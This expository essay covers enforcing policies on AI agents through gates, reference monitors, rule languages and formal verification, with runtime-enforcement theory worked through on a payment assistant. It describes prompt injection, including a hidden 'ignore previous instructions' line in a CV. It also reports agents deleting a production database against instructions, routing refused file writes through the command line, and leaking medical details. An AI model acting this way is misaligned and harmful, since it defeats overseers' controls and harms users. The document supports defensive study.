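# Combining formal specification, rule languages and behavioural monitoring to enforce AI agent policies

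## Agents, policies and the point where an action can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a request to run an outside function, such as sending an email, transferring money or deleting a file. Because tool calls have effects in the world, the people who deploy agents want limits on them. A policy states those limits in ordinary prose or a formal language. Enforcing a policy means keeping the agent within those limits even when the model makes a mistake or an outsider deceives it. Engineers have three main ways to do this from outside the model: stating the policy mathematically and proving things about it, checking each tool call against rules, or watching the run as a whole.

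### How an agent acts

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans and decides whether to call a tool on each pass. If it does, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next pass. The model only produces text. A bank balance changes because ordinary program code around the model, called the harness, reads that text and acts on it. There is therefore always a point after the agent has proposed an action and before the harness carries it out.

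A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. If a user asks an assistant to pay the plumber, the trace might contain the request, a search of the inbox, the text of the invoice, a transfer of 240 pounds, the bank's receipt and a short email to the plumber. A sequence can cause harm even when every call looks harmless. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a calendar agent finds that a work meeting clashes with the user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. It moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the colleagues concerned. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it had permission to use every tool involved.

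The designer chooses which actions the trace records, and a violation can go unnoticed if the trace omits it. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, imagine a log that records only the reading and sending of email. An agent that reads a message, leaks a password by some other route and then replies would satisfy a rule about replying to messages, because the leak never appears in the log. One remedy they discuss is to forbid every action by default except reading and answering email.

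### An assistant with four policies

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works through an assistant that acts for a user with tools for sending email and transferring money. Three policies govern it, and a fourth comes from a counterexample later in the same paper. Lightly adapted, they are:

- **P1:** never send personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- **P2:** never let the total sent to any one payee in a day exceed a fixed cap.
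- **P3:** after the user revokes access, send nothing further.
- **P4:** follow every payment with a confirmation.

These policies need quite different machinery to enforce, though they are worded much alike. P1 combines two predicates (yes-or-no tests). The first is a lookup to check whether an address is on the approved list. The second tests whether an email contains personal data, which requires a judgement about meaning, and any classifier that makes this judgement will sometimes be wrong.

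P2 needs only arithmetic, but it requires a stored running total for each payee and each day. It also requires a clock that the agent cannot influence. If the assistant could supply its own date, it could start a new allowance at any time. Agents can also be misled about the time. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a tool return a forged time to three widely used coding agents, and the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

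P3 requires remembering only whether the revocation has arrived. P4 differs from the other policies in that a missing confirmation never becomes a definite violation, because it could still come. This affects whether a runtime monitor can enforce P4 at all.

### How planted text steers an agent

An assistant that handles email reads messages from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. In this attack, someone places instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model treats that line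 as a command, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

The title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can properly prevent that attack because a database engine distinguishes commands from data, and they can make it treat the input only as data. A language model doesn't make this distinction. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate the database attack. He advises putting more effort into deterministic safeguards on what the system can do, and less into keeping hostile text away from the model.

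Indirect prompt injections have a low measured success rate per attempt, but an attacker can send as many emails as he likes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact figures will have changed. Even at a 0.5% success rate, 200 attempts would give an attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent (a crude assumption).

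### What an instruction in the prompt achieves

The easiest way to impose P1 to P4 is to write them into the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's request. Developers often do this. *ActPlane* (2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for their coding agents and classed 64% of the statements in them as policies.

Putting the policy in an agent's prompt reduces violations but does not eliminate them. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 requests that invited it to break a policy while using a tool it was allowed to use, for instance by transferring more than a set limit. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent made violating calls in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy, the figure fell to 14.8% on one test set and 13.2% on another, but the agent also refused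 about 9% of legitimate requests.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found a weaker effect: adding the organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations from 286 of 300 risky cases to 122. The experiment was a hard test of prompting because the prompt stated the general rules but left out the facts about particular people and records that the agent needed to apply them. Some of the 122 violations presumably happened because the agent lacked those facts, not because it disregarded the rules. An outside check needs such facts too, so whatever enforces P1 must have access to the approved list, regardless of what the prompt contains.

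Nathalie Baracaldo of IBM Research calls this style of control "Pretty Please" enforcement in *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026). Her leading example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. She separates hard enforcement, which is deterministic and often comes with guarantees, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model and has no guarantees. She accepts that soft enforcement may be the best option for a fuzzy aim such as discouraging flattery, but objects to using it for something like database access, where security engineers have had hard controls for decades. By that standard, P2 and P3 clearly deserve hard enforcement, while P1 is mixed because one of its two predicates is fuzzy.

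### The gate and the reference monitor

A gate is the component that decides on a proposed tool call before it takes effect. In Ray's model, it can allow the call, block it or substitute another. Timing distinguishes a gate from an alarm. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, intercepts each operation before the operating system executes it, so a denied operation never happens, and contrasts this with tools that observe events and react afterwards. A late reaction may be enough for a misfiled document, but nobody can unsend an email full of tax records.

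Some systems allow more time to decide whether to stop an action. *Kairos* (2026) can hold back an outgoing effect and decide on it later, while the agent continues provisionally. This does not work when the agent needs the real response to a request before it can continue, as when it fetches a web page. In that case, the system must decide before the request is sent.

The underlying idea is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, was writing for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The threat he had in mind was a user with legitimate access who runs a hostile program. Barriers around the building do nothing against such a person. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data, another program or a device against a list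 of what that user or program may do. He set three conditions for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof. If the program under control can alter the check, the check is worthless.
- It must always run. If the system suspends it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the first two conditions hold.

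Anderson checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against the conditions. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory, but the system switched that check off while its supervisor program worked on the user's behalf, which breaks the second condition. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would break the third condition, because the supervisor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

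In an agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted program. Li and colleagues apply the three conditions to current defences, and rules in the prompt fail all three. The model may not follow the rule, injected text in the same input can override it, and the rule's effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can inspect. Checks in the harness can meet the first two conditions, and some meet the third, though Li and colleagues consider a monitor only partly verifiable if its correctness depends on a model.

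Placing a check outside the model is not enough, because an agent may have another way to perform the same action. In 2026, coding agents used the command line to complete a file write that their file tool had refused. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) states that its guarantee holds only if the checks cover every channel through which a relevant action can reach the outside world. If the email assistant can also post to web forms, a perfect check on outgoing email does not enforce a ban on leaking personal data.

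A reference monitor also relies on many things it does not verify. Anderson assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that someone guards the hardware and that communications are secure. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising tool calls, similarly relies on the application to describe its tools correctly, classify its data sources and specify which lookups to trust. If an attacker has corrupted the address directory, the monitor will apply its rule correctly and still approve the wrong address. A monitor also cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy.

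### Three layers of enforcement

A formal specification is a policy written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a machine can check or prove things about it. The developer states what must hold and tries to prove it before the agent runs. Doshi and colleagues modelled their calendar agent in Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that searches every possible trace up to a chosen size. Without policies, the search quickly found traces in which private data reached an outside email. With the policies, it found no such traces but still found useful ones, such as moving a meeting and notifying the participants. The result applies to the model of the agent, and its value depends on how well the formal text captures what people meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that the English policy and the formal one should agree on every authorisation decision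 in every state the system can reach, but concedes that nobody can check this directly because the English is ambiguous.

A rule language is a small dedicated language for rules that allow, block or redirect a tool call. The narrower question at this layer is whether a particular call may go ahead. For P1, the rule would read roughly, "if the tool is send_email, the recipient is not on the approved list and the body contains personal data, block". The gate evaluates the rule when the call is made, and people can read the rule and argue about it. The weakness is that a rule that checks one call at a time allows ten transfers that each fall below the daily cap but together exceed it.

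Behavioural monitoring judges whether a run stays within limits over many steps, so it suits P2, P3 and P4. Some monitors are exact and evaluate the trace against a temporal formula, a statement about the order of events. Others are statistical and compare a rate or probability with a limit. Barke and Murali's collection of agent specifications includes a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, alongside rules about permissions and budgets. A statistical limit suits the fuzzy half of P1, where an operator may have to settle for knowing how often personal data gets through.

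The layers overlap in practice. Another entry in the same collection, a slightly more general version of P3, forbids any use of a capability after its revocation. Barke and Murali assign it to linear temporal logic, a standard notation for temporal formulas. The formula serves as a specification when a developer checks it against a model of the assistant before deployment, and as a monitor when she evaluates it on the trace as the trace grows. If she connects the result to the gate, so that a send after revocation never goes out, the formula also acts as a rule. Similarly, the rule for P2 is already a small monitor, because it keeps a running total for each payee.

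## Which policies a runtime monitor can enforce

P1, P2 and P3 each forbid something, while P4 requires something to happen. A gate can block an action but cannot make the agent take one, so P4 is likely to be harder to enforce. Computer scientists have worked out which policies a monitor can enforce, first for ordinary programs and, in 2026, for agents. The answer depends largely on whether the monitor can delay an action until it has observed what comes next.

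### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

A prefix of a trace is everything in it up to some point. A prefix is bad if no continuation could make the trace comply with the policy. For example, once the assistant has emailed tax records to a stranger, nothing it does next will make that trace comply with P1.

A policy is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. Formally, let P be the set of infinite traces that comply. P is a safety property if, for every infinite trace x outside P, there is a number n such that every infinite trace beginning with the first n actions of x is also outside P. P1, P2 and P3 are all safety properties. The bad prefix ends with the forbidden email for P1, the transfer that breaks the cap for P2, and the first message after revocation for P3.

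A policy is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, so whatever has happened so far, some continuation satisfies it. P4 is a liveness property because a missing confirmation could always come later. Many ordinary instructions combine safety and liveness. For example, "Pay the plumber exactly once" requires never paying twice (safety) and paying at some point (liveness). *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) cites a proof by Alpern and Schneider that every property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property.

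When a real run ends, a missing confirmation becomes a definite violation of P4, but by then a gate has no proposed action left to refuse.

Some policies depend on more than a single trace. P1 restricts each email, but a more ambitious policy would require that outsiders learn nothing about the user's medical records from anything the assistant does. Whether an email reveals a diagnosis can depend on what the assistant would have written if the diagnosis had been different, and one trace cannot show that. Security researchers call this kind of policy information flow. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) treats it as unenforceable by a monitor that sees only the current execution. Monitors sold as preventing information flow enforce a stricter policy that implies the intended one. For the assistant, the stricter policy might be a ban on all outgoing email once it has opened a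 medical file.

### Stopping the program: security automata

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to violate the policy. He modelled such a monitor as a security automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each step the program is about to take is an input to the automaton. If a rule allows that input in the current state, the program takes the step and the automaton updates its state. If no rule allows it, the monitor terminates the program.

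His simplest example, which forbids sending messages after reading a file, needs only two states. The automaton starts in a "no file read" state, where every step is acceptable. Reading a file moves it to a "file read" state, which has no transition for sending. P3 has the same structure, with the revocation in place of the file read.

Schneider argues that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes a single execution, so the policy must judge each execution on its own. The monitor cannot allow an unacceptable prefix that the program might repair later, because the program might stop before then. Any rejection must also come after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all these requirements is a safety property.

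Not every safety property can be enforced this way, because stopping the program does not always prevent the violation. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property, since a wait that has gone on too long is a bad prefix. But time keeps passing after a monitor halts the program, so the wait continues. If the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory to cover timing by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

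### Holding actions back: edit automata

Ligatti and his co-authors asked what a monitor gains if it can change a program's actions as well as halt the program. They call Schneider's kind of monitor, which can only halt the program, a truncation automaton. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can also add actions, and an edit automaton can do both.

One example of an edit automaton monitors a market where customers take apples and pay for them, in either order. A customer who takes five apples must pay for five. If the customer takes the apples first, the automaton withholds that action until the customer pays, then releases both actions together. If the customer does something else instead, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the transaction, so no apples leave the stall unpaid.

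More generally, an edit automaton can withhold actions until the sequence so far complies with the policy, then release them all at once. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any property of finite executions this way.

Which policies a monitor can enforce depends on how enforcement is defined. Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, so that everything it outputs complies with the policy, and transparent, so that it preserves the meaning of executions that already comply. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a monitor can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything. The "any property" result treats a delayed copy of a compliant execution as preserving its meaning. Under a stricter standard, each action of a compliant execution must go through before the monitor processes the next one. For programs that can take any actions in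 any order, even edit automata then enforce only safety properties, because a monitor that withholds part of a sequence that does not yet comply will have broken this standard if the sequence later becomes compliant.

Ligatti and colleagues recommend the stricter standard for interactive applications, where an action must return a value before the program can continue. Most tool calls work this way. If the monitor buffers the assistant's payment until the assistant sends a confirmation, the bank returns no receipt, so the assistant cannot truthfully confirm the payment.

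Edit automata also have practical drawbacks. In their general form they can have infinitely many states. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that those with finitely many states enforce only some of the regular properties, the patterns that a machine with fixed memory can recognise. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, objects that the person writing an edit automaton must work out where to suppress or insert actions as well as what the policy requires. He prefers to state the policy as a logical formula and generate the monitor from it.

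### Ray's theorem for agent gates

In a July 2026 preprint, Ray adapts this theory to agents. In his model, the gate receives the actions that have already taken effect, the newly proposed action and the answers to a fixed list of predicates. An allowed action takes effect at once and cannot be recalled. A blocked action has no outside effect. The model uses the strict form of transparency, which requires that on a compliant run, the actions that take effect match the proposed ones at every step.

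The gate's memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers that each hold a value (the name of the logged-in user, say) and counters, including a separate one for each key, such as each payee. Ray also assumes that the predicates are always right. The theorem then says that, for any policy that at least one trace satisfies, a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if

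- the policy is a safety property, and
- a machine with the gate's kind of memory can recognise the policy's good prefixes, meaning those that do not contain a bad prefix.

Ray proves that these conditions are enough by building the gate. It runs the machine that recognises good prefixes alongside the agent. When the agent proposes an action, the gate checks which state the action would move the machine to. If that state is bad, the gate blocks the action and leaves the machine in its current state. Otherwise it allows the action and updates the machine's state. The actions that take effect therefore never form a bad prefix, so the gate is sound. It is also transparent, because a compliant trace has only good prefixes and the gate never interferes with it.

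Conversely, no gate can be both sound and transparent for a policy that is not a safety property. Take P4, and suppose it had such a gate. Let the agent make a payment and then search the inbox forever. This trace violates P4, but every prefix of it is also the start of a compliant trace in which the confirmation comes next. At each step, transparency requires the gate to allow the action if the agent is following the compliant trace that matches so far. The gate is deterministic and has the same history and proposed action in both cases, so it must also allow the action in the violating trace. It therefore allows the whole violating trace and is not sound. The same argument works for any other policy that is not a safety property.

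The written proof has a slip at this point. Ray's formal definition of soundness rules out only bad prefixes, and he ends the argument by appealing to a bad prefix of the violating trace, but that trace was constructed to have none. The argument works if soundness has its ordinary meaning, that no violating trace gets past the gate. Ray uses that meaning in his separate discussion of the payment example.

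The remaining condition is that the gate must have a kind of memory sufficient to recognise the good prefixes. Suppose a working gate for some safety property receives a sequence of proposed actions, and we reject the sequence the first time the gate does anything other than allow. Transparency guarantees that every good prefix passes, and soundness guarantees that every sequence containing a bad prefix fails. The gate therefore recognises the good prefixes, so its kind of memory must be sufficient to do so.

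Agent gates therefore enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata. An edit automaton can enforce P4 by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate has to decide immediately. If it blocks the payment, it may stop one that would have been confirmed. If it allows the payment, it cannot retrieve the money when no confirmation comes. Ray shows that a gate that can substitute one action for another enforces the same set of policies, although a well-chosen substitute may disrupt the user less than a block. Ray also shows that a gate that decides partly at random can still enforce only safety properties.

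### The payment cap in numbers

P2 shows why the condition on memory matters. Suppose the cap is 1,000 pounds per payee per day, and the assistant proposes transfers of 400, 350 and 300 pounds to the same plumber in one day. A monitor that only checks each call against a limit of 500 pounds allows all three, although they total 1,050 pounds. A monitor that keeps a running total for each payee and day can block the third.

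| Proposed transfer | Day's total if it goes ahead | Limit of 500 per call | Running total, cap of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | allow | allow (total now 400) |
| 350 | 750 | allow | allow (total now 750) |
| 300 | 1,050 | allow | block (total stays 750) |

The limit on single calls allows all three transfers, so the plumber receives 50 pounds more than the policy permits. Enough small transfers will exceed the cap whatever the limit is. A gate with no memory can therefore enforce P2 soundly only by refusing all transfers, and then it is not transparent.

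The gate with the running total checks only whether the amount already sent plus the proposed amount is at most 1,000. After it blocks the 300 pounds, it would still allow a transfer of 250, which would bring the total to exactly 1,000. The gate keeps a separate counter for each pair of payee and day, so a transfer to the electrician, or to the plumber the next day, uses a different counter that starts at zero. The gate therefore never has to reset a counter.

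### Giving P4 a deadline

To enforce a policy like P4, a developer has to rewrite it so that a violation shows at a definite point, for example by requiring the confirmation within three actions of the payment. A payment followed by three actions without the confirmation is then a bad prefix. The gate counts the actions after each payment, and if the first two don't include the confirmation, it blocks everything else as the third.

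The strictest version requires the confirmation to be the very next action. Schneider describes such an automaton for an online seller, where the seller may only provide the service once a customer has paid. He points out that the seller can still keep the money and stop without taking a forbidden step. Likewise, an assistant that pays the plumber and then halts, or keeps proposing actions that the gate blocks, leaves the payment unconfirmed without breaking the rewritten policy. The rewritten policy also forbids some conduct that P4 allowed, such as confirming after ten actions.

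Schneider's problem with the clock also applies to "within ten minutes", although that looks like a more natural deadline. It is a safety property, but no gate can enforce it, because blocking the assistant's other actions does not stop the ten minutes from passing.

It may be better for the assistant's developer to have the harness, rather than the model, send a confirmation after every successful payment. Ligatti and colleagues note that monitors can enforce more policies when something else already restricts what the program can do. In their example, a tool rewrites programs to close all open files before they exit, so a monitor that can only stop the program can safely let it open a file. Similarly, if the harness sends the confirmations, P4 depends on ordinary code, which the developer can test, and the gate does not have to enforce it.

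### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

An enforceable policy can still be useless if it never forbids anything. For example, a developer might mistype a condition so that a rule blocks transfers only when the day's total is both above 1,000 and below 100. The rule looks protective, but no total can meet both conditions, so it never blocks a transfer. A tool that checks before deployment whether a policy forbids anything would be useful.

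Ray proves that no such tool can work for every policy if the policy language is too rich. Two counters are enough to make it too rich, provided that rules can raise them, lower them and test them for zero. The proof uses Minsky machines, which are simple computers with two such counters. No general procedure can tell whether a given Minsky machine halts. Ray turns any such machine into a policy that carries out one more of the machine's instructions each time the agent takes an action named "tick", and reaching the halt instruction counts as a violation. The policy forbids something exactly when the machine halts, so a tool that could answer the question about policies could also solve the halting problem.

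All these policies permit some runs, because Ray includes a second action that leads to a state from which no violation is possible. A gate can also enforce them easily, since it only has to carry out one instruction per proposed action. But it is impossible to determine in advance whether the gate will ever need to block an action.

The question can be settled for Ray's more restricted class of policies. In this class, counters can only go up, and each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. The rules for one payee cannot depend on another payee's total. Ray proves that the question is in PSPACE for this class, so a computer can settle it with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the policy, although the time may grow exponentially.

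Two simplifications make this possible. Totals never fall, so the tool can treat every total above the cap as the same value. With a cap of 1,000 in whole pounds, it needs to consider only 1,002 values: 0 to 1,000, and "over". The same rule applies to each payee independently, so any run that breaks the cap for one payee contains a run with only that payee that also breaks it. The tool can therefore analyse one payee, however many the assistant will deal with.

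The class covers P2 and P3, along with rate limits and rules that require a login before access. A policy can easily fall outside the class by accident. For example, if refunds from the plumber restore part of the day's allowance, the counter has to go down. Keeping payments and refunds in separate counters that only rise does not help, because the rule would then have to compare the two, and Ray notes that comparing counters can make the question undecidable again. Ray's method therefore no longer applies, though some policies with refunds may still be possible to analyse. Ray proved his results on paper. He also ran a program that compared the simplified counters with real ones for caps up to three, which he describes as a check for errors and not a machine-checked proof.

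### The assumption about predicates

By Ray's theorem, P1 is the easiest of the four policies to enforce. If a predicate always identified personal data correctly, the gate would need no memory. In practice a classifier makes that judgment, so the gate exactly enforces a different policy, which is to block any email the classifier flags unless the recipient is on the list. Personal data that the classifier misses still goes out. The theorem doesn't limit how often this happens, because that depends on the classifier's error rate.

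Predicates that look exact can also be wrong. The word "payee" is a weak point in P2. If the plumber has two bank accounts and the gate counts by account number, he can receive 2,000 pounds in a day while both counters stay within the cap.

The theorem guarantees soundness for every possible stream of proposals, including those from an agent that attackers have taken over or one that tries something else after each refusal. It does not guarantee that the agent will still finish its task after a refusal.

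## Writing a policy formally and proving properties before the agent runs

Ray's theorem assumes an exactly stated policy, but the people responsible for an assistant usually have only a sentence, such as P3's "after the user revokes access, send nothing further". Someone has to translate that sentence into a formula before a machine can prove anything about the policy. The proof relies on that formula, so it won't reveal mistakes in the translation.

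### From a sentence to a formula

A developer who wants to formalise P3 first chooses the events. The sentence mentions a revocation and a sending. A revocation could count from the moment the user types "stop" or from the moment the harness records it. The harness can act only on what it has recorded, so she picks the recorded event. She also needs a predicate for sending. An email obviously counts, while a transfer of money is less clear. Suppose she includes only emails and writes

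□(revoke → □¬send)

The box means "at every point from now on", the arrow means "if ... then", and ¬ means "not". The formula means that no email goes out from the moment a revocation occurs.

The policy's owner may not read logic but can still judge examples. The developer writes a few short traces, works out what the formula does with each, and asks the owner what should happen.

| Trace | Formula | Owner |
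|---|---|---|
| email, revoke | allow | allow |
| revoke, email | forbid | forbid |
| revoke, transfer | allow | forbid |
| revoke, restore access, email | forbid | allow |

The formula and the owner disagree twice. The developer can fix the transfer by widening the predicate to cover money. The last trace needs a new event for restoring access, and a different formula:

□(revoke → (¬send W restore))

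W stands for "weak until". The assistant sends nothing until access returns, and if access never returns, it never sends anything again. The new version matches the owner's answer on all four traces, but it might not match on another. For instance, it forbids a last email telling the user which payments are still pending, which the owner may never have considered.

### From a requirement to a specification

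Doshi and colleagues begin a step earlier, with what could go wrong. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use in aviation. The developer lists the people whom the agent affects and what each of them values, turns each value into a possible loss, and asks which behaviour would cause that loss. For the agent that moves calendar events, they arrive at two requirements, shortened here:

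- **REQ1:** notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- **REQ2:** whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all other attendees.

A program cannot check "essential" or "promptly" as they stand, so Doshi and colleagues refine the requirements into specifications:

- **SPEC1:** all details of an event are private to people who do not attend it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private, and each call to send_email must exclude data that is private to the recipient. The user may confirm how private an item is.
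- **SPEC2:** one send_email to every attendee must directly follow each call to update_event.

SPEC1 replaces a judgement about what is essential with a check of a guest list. The colleagues in the meeting are not guests at the medical appointment, so its title must not reach them. This requires a privacy label on every piece of text, including sentences the model composes from several sources. Doshi and colleagues want tools to label the data they return, which works only if the tools label it correctly.

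The refinement also changes the meaning in small ways. SPEC2 replaces REQ2's *other* attendees with every attendee, so read literally, it requires the agent to also email the user about a change the user has just approved. "Directly" is also stricter than "promptly", because the agent cannot look up an address between the update and the emails. These slips would do little harm in a calendar, but they are easy to miss even with both versions side by side.

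For the formal check, Doshi and colleagues define a predicate that is true whenever private data reaches a tool that should not receive it. They also model the steps that can make a disclosure legitimate, such as the user's confirmation. Alloy then looks for a trace in which the predicate is true despite those steps.

### Letting a language model translate

Few policy owners can write specifications like these. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) describe translating a domain expert's intent into a formal document as a bottleneck. Autoformalisation uses a language model to do this translation.

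Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a pipeline that produces rules in Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon that a gate can evaluate at each tool call. The pipeline has four stages:

1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and generates a schema, which lists the actions and data that a rule may refer to.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the schema, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the policy documents, and writes candidate rules.
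3. A "hard critic", which is ordinary software, checks the syntax and confirms that the rules fit the schema. It also looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. It returns any errors to the generator, up to three times.
4. A "soft critic", which consists of two passes by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text.

The hard critic's search for rules with no effect resembles the check that Ray proved impossible for policies with unrestricted counters. Cedar avoids that difficulty because it keeps no state of its own. Mondl and colleagues describe the resulting policies as formally verified, but the hard critic shows only that the rules are well formed and consistent. Only a language model checks their meaning, and it may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way the generator did.

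Mondl and colleagues evaluated their pipeline on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, but in an earlier study, Hong and colleagues had written one with 88 rules and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues gave the same policy to their pipeline, then replayed recorded runs from that study through the Cedar rules and counted how many the rules would have blocked.

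In 300 ordinary runs with Hong's guardrails active, the agent violated none of the 23 hand-coded rules. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of those runs (55.7%). They also blocked 42 of 49 runs in which the prompts were designed to push the agent into a violation. Mondl and colleagues conclude that their pipeline covers more of the policy than the hand-coded version.

This evidence for coverage is indirect, because a rule set can block more runs either by covering more of the policy or by being too strict. A list of the rules that blocked something contains 15 from the policy text, which is fewer than 23, but the list omits rules that never had occasion to block anything. Another 14 rules came from the code of Hong's tool server, which Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed into Cedar to make the comparison fair.

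The Cedar rules also show signs of being too strict. Of the 300 ordinary runs, 86 attempted to write to a medical record, and the rules blocked 85 of those. In another condition, where the agent had only basic web tools, they blocked all 89 runs that attempted a write. A rule forbidding all writes would have scored at least as well. The two rules triggered most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before any write. A live agent could respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, but the replay used recordings, so it doesn't show how many of these tasks would eventually have succeeded. Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage and did not test whether the agents could still do their work.

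The rules also blocked 82 ordinary runs that attempted no write. This conflicts with the paper's remark that such runs are impossible to block. Some rules evidently also apply to reading, including one that limits how broadly an agent may search.

### How often a translation has the right meaning

A more direct test compares a model's translation with a correct one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) had the right meaning. PDDL describes a planning problem by its starting situation, its goal and the available actions.

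The ends of the range are two results from a benchmark called Planetarium, not a spread over many current models. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without worked examples, and the higher one is for the best model that had received extra training for the task. Dantas and colleagues found Planetarium through a 2025 survey of planning research. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the lower figure dates from 2024 or 2025 and is for a model several generations old. The task was also different, since a planning problem states a goal to reach and an agent's policy mostly states what to avoid. The figures therefore cannot be used as an error rate for Gemini 3 Pro writing Cedar, and Mondl and colleagues do not report one.

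The gap between correct form and correct meaning probably carries over. GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but about seven in ten were valid but had the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues find a similar gap for temporal formulas. Leading models write well-formed formulas over 90% of the time, but no study in the survey reports an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks.

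A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning is dangerous because every later check can succeed. Suppose the owner of the payment assistant says, "Never pay an invoice until the user has approved it." A model translates this as

¬pay W approve

The syntax is correct, the events exist, and the formula does forbid something, since the assistant cannot pay before any approval. But after the user approves the plumber's invoice, the formula permits every later payment, including one to a stranger. A verifier that checks the assistant against it will report no violation, and the report will be true of the formula. The owner wanted a separate condition for each invoice *i*:

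¬pay(i) W approve(i)

Dantas and colleagues call the result of such a check false assurance. The owner may be worse off than if she had no proof if the tool's finding of no violations leads her to stop looking at payments herself.

Some translation tools ask the user about ambiguous requirements, and others split long requirements into simpler parts before translating them. According to Dantas and colleagues, both methods reduce errors in meaning but don't eliminate them. Testing the formula on short traces, as with P3, would expose this mistake once someone tried a trace with one approval and two payments, but the hard part is thinking of that trace.

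### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A program can search for such cases if the developer separately states what must never happen. The usual tool is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which takes a formula with unknowns, such as numbers or pieces of text, and searches for values that make the formula true. It returns an example if it finds one, or "unsatisfiable" if it proves that none exists. It runs out of time on some formulas.

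To prove that a rule always works, the developer asks the solver for a case in which the rule fails. An unsatisfiable answer then covers every possible input, however many there are. Take P2, the cap of 1,000 pounds per payee per day, and suppose the developer's rule allows a transfer whenever the day's total so far is at most 1,000. She tries it with a total of 200, which it allows, and a total of 1,200, which it blocks. Both tests pass. She then asks the solver for values that satisfy all of these conditions:

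- total ≥ 0 and amount > 0
- total ≤ 1,000 (the rule allows the transfer)
- total + amount > 1,000 (the transfer breaks the cap)

The solver might return a total of 1,000 and an amount of 1, because the rule doesn't add the proposed transfer to the total. When she corrects the rule to total + amount ≤ 1,000, the conditions contradict each other, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a tool that proves properties of policies written in the Common Expression Language, a small language for writing conditions. The tool uses the SMT solver Z3. Google released it because agents now write policies themselves. An agent may fit a policy so closely to the existing tests that the policy passes them all but fails on untested inputs.

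### Checking a change in permissions

Agents also ask for new permissions while they work. OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for agents, confines an agent to a sandbox and controls which network requests leave it. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, after a refusal the agent inspects the current policy, can read recent log entries, and proposes an additional rule. The system holds the proposal as a draft until a developer approves or rejects it. If the developer approves, the sandbox loads the new rule and the agent may retry the action once.

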